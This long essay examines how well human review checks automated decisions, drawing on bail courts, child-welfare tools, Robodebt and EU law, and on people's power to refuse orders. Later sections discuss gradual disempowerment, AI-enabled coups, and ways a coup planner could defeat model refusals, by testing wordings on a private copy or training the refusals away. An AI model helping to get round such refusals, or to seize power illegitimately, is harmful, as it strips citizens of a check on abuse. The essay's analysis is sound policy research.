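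| Arrangement | Machine right 80% of the time | Machine guessing at random | Machine always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Three people voting | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Machine alone | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| One person with the machine's advice | 75% | 68% | 56% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 83% | 70% | 49% |

The tree is the most accurate arrangement when the machine works normally, and it remains fairly accurate under random failure. If the machine is always wrong, the tree is less accurate than one person alone, because the machine has one of the three votes. People would probably notice that the machine was always wrong and stop trusting it, but they might not notice if it were wrong only on a few cases that an attacker had chosen. A vote among three people is equally accurate in every column, but it is less accurate than the machine or the tree when the machine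 works normally, and it takes more work.

The tree's gains also come partly from adding a second person, which it did in 20% to 49% of cases. When that person was one of the less able judges, the tree did worse than advice alone. It did much better when that person was one of the best, so a hospital could reserve its senior specialists for cases where a junior doctor and the AI disagree.

Berger and colleagues assembled the results of both studies from decisions that people had already made alone, so nobody worked under the procedure itself. In a real clinic, the first doctor might take less care, knowing that a machine and perhaps a colleague would also judge the case. The second doctor would know that every case they received was disputed. The shirking that Sagan described among guards could therefore reduce the benefit of the tree, and measuring any reduction would require a trial in which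 people work under the procedure.

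## Records of human review in courts, welfare offices and firms

Bail judges, child-protection workers and hiring managers have been overriding computer recommendations for years, and their employers have kept records of the decisions. These records show how people behave when their choices affect real defendants, children and job applicants, but they often lack the facts needed to tell good overrides from bad ones.

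### Why override records are hard to read

Court records can show that a judge was too lenient, but not that a judge was too strict. Suppose a judge jails 100 defendants whom a model recommended releasing until their trials. Nobody can tell how many would have missed a court date if released. If the judge instead releases 100 defendants whom the model recommended jailing, the records will show how many got into trouble.

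In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges who could override an algorithm. No one can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could therefore be anything from 0% to 98%, with the limits set by assuming that these defendants would all have behaved well or all badly. Narrowing that range requires further assumptions.

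Reviewers may also know things that are not in the data. The judges' files sometimes mentioned homelessness or mental illness, which the algorithm did not use. A researcher who sees only the score may mistake a well-informed override for an arbitrary one. Reviewers can also override a score they accept because they have other aims. A child-protection worker might decide not to investigate a high-risk family because a colleague visited it last week.

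### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The strongest evidence in favour of reviewers comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to score the risk to the children from 1 to 20. Some of the highest-risk calls were labelled "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

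The tool sometimes read zeros in place of facts that were in the county's records. Most scores were still correct or nearly so, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and with what the workers had done. Creating such errors deliberately in an experiment would have been unethical.

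Workers were good at recognising scores that were too low. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The agency later provided services in more than half of the underestimated cases that workers investigated, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers' suspicions seem to have been well founded.

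The workers were less good at recognising scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls with the mandatory label, and 57% of those that had the label only because of the fault. The 57% is not an error rate, because a call that should have scored 16 may still deserve a visit. But the nine-point difference is modest, and below the highest scores there was little sign that workers noticed inflated ones. They were better at catching scores that were too low, which is the more harmful error if missing a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit.

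De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers could detect errors. The workers had heard the call themselves and could look up the original records, so the fault did not affect everything they relied on. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The tool did not explain its scores, which may have encouraged them to check the records. The study cannot show which of these reasons mattered most. Bainbridge's argument about lost practice implies that workers trained after the tool arrived might do worse.

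The workers corrected individual cases but apparently did not realise that the tool was faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing workers the tool's inputs might have revealed the problem, or might have discouraged them from checking the original data.

The county later added a default in the other direction. According to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report from the county's human services department, the tool defaults to no investigation if the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override this and regularly do. But the default makes it harder to correct scores that are too low, which are the errors workers had been best at catching.

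### Bail judges and their overrides

The evidence from bail courts is much less favourable to reviewers. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on past cases from New York City and compared its choices with those of judges. Nobody could observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so the researchers relied on the fact that cases were assigned almost at random, giving lenient and strict judges similar defendants. The model could start with the people lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was known, and select the riskiest to jail until it matched the jailing rate of a stricter judge.

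In one simulation, using the model reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These are estimates of what a court could achieve if it followed the model. The judges in the comparison were not reviewing its recommendations.

Angelova and colleagues studied judges who reviewed an algorithm's recommendations to release or jail defendants in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the jail recommendations. For each judge, the researchers estimated what would have happened if the algorithm alone had released the same share of defendants, so a judge would not count as less accurate just for being more lenient than the algorithm.

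On average, the judges' overrides increased the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly seven in ten would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only new violent crimes, so the judges do not seem to have accepted more minor errors to prevent serious ones.

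The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They were as experienced as the others and overrode it about as often, so a count of overrides would not have identified them. They seem to have done better because of how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the other judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The other judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

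Ten per cent of 62 judges is only about six people, and *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, treats the evidence about why they did better as suggestive. The judges also usually decided from the file before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. Judges who questioned defendants properly might learn more information that the algorithm lacked.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

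*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) also found that frequent overrides of a hiring test were associated with worse results. It examined 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer, which was valuable to the firms because the typical worker left after 99 days.

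Managers who more often chose lower-rated applicants over higher-rated ones hired people who left sooner. A one-standard-deviation increase in a manager's rate of such exceptions was associated with 6% less time in the job, or about six days for a typical worker.

Managers might have had good reasons to reject the higher-rated applicants, so Hoffman and colleagues looked at people whom managers had first passed over for an applicant rated red but had hired in a later month. Those rated green stayed about 14% longer than those rated red, and those rated yellow stayed about 12% longer. Where firms recorded hourly output, the study found no evidence that managers' exceptions led to more productive hires.

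The records did not include job offers, so some apparent overrides may be cases where higher-rated applicants turned the job down. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that managers' judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs, and that strict limits could demoralise managers or waste the best managers' knowledge.

### Field trials from 2025 and 2026

In recent trials, researchers have randomly varied whether an algorithm helps officials or replaces them. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 children reported to a US child-protection agency. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate, and for a random selection of families they could consult a risk score. Access to the score reduced later hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, although the teams did not investigate more families overall.

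The teams' notes suggest that the score drew their attention to changes in a family's circumstances, and they did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. The tool also reduced children's risk of the most severe 1% of measured harm, which is rare direct evidence about severe failures. But the main test of whether teams had chosen the right families to investigate was only marginally significant.

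A trial in Northampton County had similar results. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) found that supervisors with access to a risk score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and that later reports of maltreatment fell. Both trials show that an algorithm can help people make decisions, but not that people improve an algorithm's decisions. For legal and practical reasons, Grimon and Mills could not test the algorithm alone. They estimate that it would have done worse than the teams, but the estimate depends on assumptions about cases that the algorithm never decided.

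Two experiments in Senegal compared algorithms with officials and reached opposite conclusions. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) compared property tax valuations by officials and by algorithms with those of professional assessors. Algorithms that followed fixed rules were more accurate than officials and than methods that combined the two. The officials' main problem was limited knowledge, not collusion with taxpayers.

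In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (2025), Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues let tax inspectors choose half of a country's annual audits and an algorithm choose the other half. The algorithm's audits detected 47% less tax evasion in the World Bank version of the paper and 89% less in another version, so the direction of the result is clearer than its size. Inspectors were also about 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits that the algorithm had chosen. They could therefore reduce the effect of the algorithm's selections, whether good or bad, by not acting on them.

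Managers also assigned cases better than an algorithm at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) found that the algorithm reduced the share of cases that analysts completed on time by five percentage points.

These results suggest that reviewers help when they have relevant information that the machine lacks and can tell it from irrelevant details. The Allegheny workers had such information, and the Senegalese tax inspectors probably did too. The officials who valued property had little to add, while most of the bail judges had extra information but used it badly.

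### Robodebt

The Australian government removed a human check from decisions about welfare debts. When tax records suggested that someone on benefits had under-reported their earnings, an official used to look into the case and could ask the employer for details. Officials completed about 20,000 such reviews a year. From 2016 an automated scheme, which became known as Robodebt, sent up to 20,000 notices a week.

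The scheme often wrongly assumed that people earned the same amount every fortnight. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records gave totals for longer periods, which the system averaged. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then had no income and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual earnings of A$26,000 average A$1,000 a fortnight. She correctly reported no income while on benefits, but the system would calculate that she had failed to report A$1,000 in each of those fortnights and owed money.

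In the notice, the government asked the student to confirm or correct her earnings, which could require payslips from several years earlier. If she did not respond or could not find the payslips, the government could use the average to calculate a debt. In practice, the burden of proof was on her rather than the government. Ordinary people bore a similar burden in the Dutch childcare benefits and British Post Office scandals, which a later section discusses.

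The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. In July 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". By the commission's figures, it saved about A$406 million but cost about A$971 million, a net loss of roughly A$565 million.

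Removing the officials was only part of the failure. They had sometimes used averaging themselves, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that relying on it would conflict with the law. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled against debts calculated by averaging, but they had no power to stop the government from repeating the error. The department accepted their rulings in individual cases and kept the scheme until a court challenge in 2019.

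### What European law asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many that organisations use in hiring, public benefits, policing and courts. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, reviewers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
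- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene or stop it safely

Organisations that use these systems must also assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee them. For some systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

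The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules.

Article 14 gives reviewers important powers, but it does not set a minimum share of errors that they must catch or specifically require a comparison between reviewed decisions and the machine's own. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study made the scoring system's decisions worse, even though they had training in the system, a list of its inputs and complete freedom to override it.

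### Blame, legitimacy and the right to appeal

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies call for, and that requiring it anyway makes flawed systems seem acceptable. Governments and vendors can then point to the reviewer instead of fixing the system or deciding not to use it.

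Officials in Allegheny County gave the kind of response that worries Green. AP reported research showing that the county's tool had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for mandatory investigation, and the officials replied that social workers could always override it. This reply has some force, because the workers disagreed with about a third of the scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that they often did so sensibly. But it does not explain why the tool produced such a pattern.

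Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it. This process would be slower, but it would have required someone to test the bail judges' overrides before relying on them.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person nearest a failed automated system, such as a reviewer, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person takes the blame, which protects the system and those who built it. One of her examples is the Three Mile Island accident, which many people blamed on the operators. A control-room light had suggested that a valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

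An algorithm can also protect reviewers from blame. The economist Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same. Albright suggests that judges had less to fear from a mistake if they could say they had followed the recommendation.

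Greater public scrutiny does not necessarily improve reviewers' judgement. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote, but released defendants got into trouble about as often as before. Judges are unlikely to face press coverage for jailing someone unnecessarily.

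Defenders of human review reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several others, including giving reasons for a decision, treating the person affected with dignity and making someone accountable. A person who is refused a benefit may need to speak to an official who can consider evidence the system did not collect. The Australian student with her payslips needed such an official, whether or not officials were more accurate than the system on average.

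This is a good argument for appeals, but a weaker one for having a person approve every decision. An official who approves hundreds of cases without reading them cannot give honest reasons for any of them. An appeal can provide a proper hearing with far less human work, but it helps only people who know they can appeal and have the time and documents to do so. Many people paid Robodebt claims without appealing, so an organisation that relies on appeals also needs to look for errors in decisions that nobody contests.

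## Historical evidence on participation as a check on institutions

The participation claim rests on people's ability to withhold cooperation, so it does not require them to be good judges. Landemore's case for including everyone rests instead on what people know. Even a government with a machine that decided better than any citizen would have to take some account of citizens as long as it needed them to pay taxes, staff its offices and guard its prisons.

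Suppose an order to arrest opposition politicians succeeds only if at least 80 of 100 officers carry it out. If each officer independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the order fails less than 0.1% of the time. If the chance is 30%, it fails about 98% of the time. But if machines do most of the work and only 20 officers are needed, the order succeeds about 99% of the time even when each officer has a 70% chance of refusing, because on average 30 of the 100 will still comply.

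### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove this check without any machine trying to seize power. They say economies and states broadly give people what they want because people control them in two ways. People exert explicit control when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy, and implicit control because these systems cannot run without their work. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

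In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work more cheaply, less money reaches people, and firms have less reason to serve them. A firm that keeps people in charge out of principle may lose business to one that doesn't. People may also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes workers easier to replace.

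The same could happen to the state. A government that taxes AI companies has less need for educated, healthy workers, and one with automated police and soldiers has less reason to fear mutiny. Elections might continue, but citizens would no longer be able to back up their votes with strikes and uprisings, and AI surveillance could help the government stop protests before they grew.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state protected people from the economy, for example by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, people would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot secure basic necessities. Either could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

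Rulers and employers have often treated people terribly while depending completely on their labour. Cotton planters in the American South could not have run their plantations without enslaved workers. After the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, labourers in England eventually won higher wages, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later bound peasants to the land. The historian Robert Brenner used this contrast in 1976 to argue that a shortage of workers does not by itself determine how powerful they become. People's work gives them power only if they can withhold it without suffering more than they can bear, and usually only if many of them do so together.

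### States that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues' main existing example of a government that needs its people less is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil. Its rulers can leave citizens untaxed and spend this money on keeping soldiers and powerful families loyal.

Experimental evidence suggests that taxation makes people want a say in government. *The participation dividend of taxation* reports a trial in a large Congolese city, where the state tried to collect a property tax in a random selection of 356 neighbourhoods. The share of people who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about five percentage points, or 31%, more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or submit an evaluation of the government. This suggests that people who are asked to pay expect something in return, though attending a meeting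 does not guarantee that officials will act.

Researchers disagree more about whether oil money keeps whole countries from becoming democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that earlier studies covered too short a period and compared countries that differed in many ways besides oil. Using data going back to 1800, they found no general tendency for resource wealth to prevent democracy.

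Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed these data and concluded that each side was partly right. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from developing countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and the money began to reach the rulers. The table shows how the pattern changed for countries that produced at least $100 worth of oil and gas per person a year.

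| Period | Transitions to democracy |
|---|---|
| 1940 to 1980 | Oil producers and other countries at almost the same rate |
| After 1980 | Other countries at more than twice the rate of oil producers |

When Andersen and Ross raised the threshold to $500, countries below it were five times as likely to become democratic after 1980. Haber and Menaldo had correctly pointed out that most of the 53 resource-reliant countries they examined grew more democratic over time. However, countries without oil democratized much more.

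The timing supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because oil seems to have mattered only once the government received the money. But most of this evidence is about dictatorships that survived, while their argument is largely about democracies that might decay. Wiens, Poast and Clark, in *The Political Resource Curse*, examined 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 and found that dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to democratise. They note that the theory does not necessarily imply a danger to existing democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, conclude that Guyana's enormous recent oil discovery has not fundamentally changed its politics, although production began only in 2019.

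Some of oil's apparent effect on democracy may also come from which countries exist. According to the University of Virginia, the political scientists David Waldner and Benjamin Smith use the Arabian Peninsula to argue that this kind of selection has distorted research on oil. Without oil and the foreign protection it attracted, larger neighbours might have absorbed some of the small Gulf monarchies, which would then not appear in the data as countries that oil had kept undemocratic.

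The comparison with AI is also limited because oil revenue replaces taxpayers but not soldiers. Gulf states still rely on millions of migrant workers, who have few political rights and whom the authorities can deport if they strike. If AI replaced soldiers and workers as well as taxpayers, the effect could be larger than any in the oil data, but those data are not evidence that it would be.

### Famine and democracy

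The economist Amartya Sen wrote in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine had ever taken place in a functioning democracy. His main contrast was between India and China. Up to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, but India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947, despite some very bad harvests. Sen used an estimate of about 30 million deaths for the famine that began in China in 1958, while other estimates range from 15 to 45 million.

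Sen argued that democracy helps prevent famine because an elected government that lets people starve will probably lose the next election, and because a free press tells both the government and the voters what is happening. Chinese officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, and no newspaper could contradict them. According to Sen, the authorities at one point believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did.

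China is a difficult case for the idea of implicit control, because its government depended on the labour of hundreds of millions of peasants and its policies still starved them. India had explicit control, which China lacked. Sen also observed that famines rarely affect more than 5% to 10% of a population. The victims therefore have too few votes to protect themselves, and depend on better-fed people hearing about them and caring.

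The political scientist Olivier Rubin pointed to deadly food crises under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 as exceptions to Sen's claim. Whether they count depends on how many deaths make a famine and how well a democracy must function. If defenders keep tightening either definition, the claim becomes impossible to refute. Alex de Waal, who studies famine and conflict, argued in *Famine Crimes* (1997) that elections are not enough to prevent famine, and that India was protected by a long political struggle that had made famine a scandal no government could survive.

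Sen never claimed that democracy prevents ordinary hunger. In 1989, he and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that about 3.9 million fewer people would have died in India each year if its normal death rate had matched China's. At that rate, India had as many excess deaths every eight years as China had in its famine. Democratic participation seems to have protected India from famine, which is rare and severe, but not from the chronic malnutrition and other steady deprivation that killed more people over time, perhaps because famine gets more news coverage.

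### Users who make their own rules

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described herders who share a pasture. Each gains the full value of an extra cow but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing, so together they ruin the land. Hardin thought only private ownership or outside regulation could prevent this.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which the users of a shared resource managed it themselves. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let nobody send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Neighbours could easily check this, and the village was still using the pasture in common more than four centuries later. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified features that lasting arrangements shared. Most of the people bound by the rules could help change them, monitors answered to the users or were users themselves,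 and penalties for a first offence were small.

Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested part of this in the laboratory in 1992. Volunteers who shared an imaginary resource and could not communicate obtained about a fifth of the possible profit. Groups that could talk once and then chose to fine members who broke their agreement obtained about nine tenths, even after paying for the fines. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies from outside the laboratory and found that Ostrom's principles were well supported, although most of the studies could not separate cause from effect.

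Although a sensor could count Törbel's cows more reliably than a neighbour could, the village would still need a way to change the grazing limit if a landslide destroyed half the pasture. The people who graze their cows there would notice the damage first and lose most from a bad rule. This benefit of participation is different from the power to stop work, and it is local. Users who govern a resource well may exclude outsiders, and the economist Bina Agarwal found that village forest groups in South Asia often left out the women who gathered the firewood.

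### Orders that people refused

On 13 March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, head of the German government. The elected ministers fled. Trade unions and the governing Social Democrats called a general strike, which about 12 million workers joined. Civil servants in Berlin refused to carry out Kapp's instructions or, at the central bank, to give him money, and he gave up after four days.

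Another refusal had allowed the rebels to take the city. When ministers asked the army to defend the government, General Hans von Seeckt and most of his colleagues declined to send soldiers against other soldiers. Within one week, people in key positions had refused to cooperate first with the elected government and then with the men who had overthrown it.

A refusal does not always stop an order from being carried out. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded an army stationed near Beijing, refused to lead it against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The authorities jailed him and gave the job to other officers, whose troops killed at least hundreds of people. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the government still had as many willing commanders as it needed.

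*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, found that among 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government or win territory, 53% of the mainly nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They attribute the difference partly to higher participation in nonviolent campaigns, which makes soldiers and officials more likely to change sides. But campaigns may also stay peaceful because their chances are already good, so nonviolence may not explain the whole gap. Chenoweth later reported that only about a third of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, so governments may be learning to withstand them.

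### When people obey or abuse their discretion

People with the power to refuse have often taken part in terrible crimes. *Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, examines a German police battalion of about 500 men. In July 1942 its commander told them to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a Polish village, and offered to excuse anyone who felt unable to do it. About a dozen men accepted at first. Browning estimates that 10% to 20% of those assigned to the shooting eventually avoided it, and the rest killed about 1,500 people. Fear of punishment is not a good explanation, because in decades of trials no defendant could document a case of severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

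Historians disagree about why the men killed. Browning emphasised conformity and deference to authority, while Daniel Goldhagen blamed a murderous hatred of Jews that he believed most Germans shared. On either account, the battalion's dependence on its members did not protect the victims, because the power to refuse lay with the killers and the killing did not require the victims' cooperation.

Browning drew on experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram conducted at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, and the other person was an actor. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

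Nick Haslam and colleagues combined 21 versions of Milgram's experiment in 2014 and found that about 44% of participants obeyed to the end. Gina Perry and colleagues examined Milgram's own records and reported in 2020 that people who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. The experiments therefore probably overstate how many people will knowingly torture a stranger on request. In one of Milgram's variations, two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, and only four of 40 participants continued to 450 volts. If refusal spreads like this, a few public refusals can quickly raise the chance that enough people refuse, so a ruler has good reason to keep those refusals out of sight.

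Officials can also use their discretion for their own benefit. In a 2007 study, Marianne Bertrand and colleagues followed people applying for driving licences in Delhi. About 71% of those who obtained one had not taken the official driving test, usually because they had paid an agent with contacts in the licensing office. When the researchers arranged an independent test, 62% of the new licence holders failed it.

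In Mississippi, county officials could ask would-be voters to interpret a passage of the state constitution and then decide whether the answer was good enough. They used this power to keep Black citizens off the register. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended such tests and allowed the federal government to send its own examiners. By 1967, about 60% of eligible Black residents were registered, up from about 7%. Removing the local officials' discretion let many more people participate. An automatic system that registered every adult would have treated Black residents better than those officials did.

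### Objections to the 2025 argument

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people may lose their wages but doubts that they would lose their wealth. By default, people own the capital, so the income from AI would go to them, and governments could tax anything the AI systems earned for themselves. On this view, it is more likely that a few owners and officials would gain extreme power. The paper rates the chance that everyone would lose power, without AI pursuing its own aims, as perhaps a tenth of the chance of that result or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It argues that a few dozen leaders with honest AI advisers should be able to see that they are about to lose control, and agree to stop.

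This is a serious objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power. It gives most people little comfort, because it includes the concession that a state has less reason to serve citizens whose work it no longer needs. Ownership may also be less secure than it looks. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that English landowners lost power to industrialists during the Industrial Revolution, despite starting with most of the advantages.

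*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests waiting, since a gradual problem leaves time for people to study it and for powerful AI to help solve it. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* treats leaving the problem to future AI as one way researchers avoid it. The case for waiting depends on people still having some leverage when they notice the problem. If an officer corps needs 80 willing members today and 20 in ten years, there will be no obvious sign of when refusals stop mattering.

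Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' argument leaves out conflict. In their account, each loss of influence leads to another, and society slides towards catastrophe with little opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise against it and sometimes reverse it, so fear of advanced AI may disrupt society before the technology does. The general strike of 1920 supports this view of how people behave. But the strikers won because the economy could not run without them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that dependence to disappear.

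Nobody has yet measured gradual disempowerment in institutions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal definition, without which the process could not be detected even in military AI. The nearest large study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), concerns individuals. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement or make personal decisions for them. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Two of the study's four authors also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

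In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received higher approval than average. Consumer choice, a form of explicit control, cannot discourage a product's harmful effects if customers prefer the harmful version.

### Keeping or replacing the check

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many important decisions AI systems make, taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They expect rules that limit AI to be stopgaps, because companies will try to evade costly rules and countries that adopt them alone may fall behind.

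Another approach is to design AI systems to refuse. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues that developers should make AI agents refuse illegal actions, especially when the agents work for the government. Otherwise, it argues, officials could replace employees, who might object, with "AI henchmen" that never would. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by researchers at the non-profit Forethought, makes a similar recommendation. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 notes that illegitimate seizures of power used to need the help of many people. It asks Claude to refuse to help with them, as a soldier or official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

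Such refusals would work somewhat differently from human ones. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of judging a given order unlawful, and 100 copies of it always judge alike. The copies would block the order 30% of the time, whereas the 100 independent officers would have blocked it 98% of the time. If the chance of refusal is only 10%, the copies would block the order more often than the officers, who would almost never block it. Real officers fall somewhere between identical and independent judgment, since they watch what their colleagues do.

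Someone planning a coup could also test orders on a private copy of the model until they found a wording it wouldn't refuse, which no general can safely do with soldiers. Whoever controls the training can remove the refusals altogether. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want to bar the government from deploying AI agents that don't follow the law, but someone outside the government's control would have to enforce that rule.

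It is also hard to say which orders a machine should refuse. Mississippi's registration test was legal until Congress suspended it, so an AI registrar that followed every law might have administered it perfectly. An AI that acted on its own moral judgment might have refused to administer the test, but it might also have refused, as von Seeckt did, to defend an elected government.

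## What happens when systems act faster than people can respond

People can refuse an order or correct a machine's mistake only if they have time. A fast system may cause harm before anyone reacts, or produce more decisions than anyone can read.

### Delay and volume

A fault keeps doing harm while people notice it, work out what is wrong and stop the system. If a faulty system loses £10,000 a minute, and staff need five minutes to notice the fault, 20 to understand it and five to stop the system, the loss is £300,000. A system working 100 times as fast would lose the same amount in 18 seconds. Delay matters even more if the fault spreads. If the number of affected computers doubles every five minutes, a fault that starts in one computer will affect 64 after half an hour and 4,096 after an hour.

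Volume is a separate limit on human review. If a system generates 1,000 approval requests an hour and each takes 30 seconds to consider, keeping up takes more than eight people working without a pause. Eight people can handle 960 requests an hour, so the queue grows by 40 an hour and reaches 320 by the end of an eight-hour day. Four people could keep up by spending about 14 seconds on each request, but a record of approvals would not show that the reviews had been shorter.

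### Military decisions made in minutes

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. American missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and his superiors needed some of that time to decide how to respond, so Petrov had only minutes. He told them it was a false alarm. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warnings.

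Petrov knew things that the system could not take into account. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, he knew the system was new and unreliable, and radar operators had seen nothing. Still, he later told the BBC that he had thought the odds of the alarm being real were about 50-50. He also said that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues had learned to give and obey orders. If his education made the difference, cognitive diversity helped, but only because he happened to be on duty that night.

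On 3 July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had less than four minutes to decide whether the aircraft was a threat. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members told the captain it was descending towards them. The Navy's investigation concluded that the equipment had worked, and that stress had probably led the crew to distort the data to fit the attack they expected. The captain of a nearby frigate had followed the same aircraft and judged it harmless, but he had no part in the decision.

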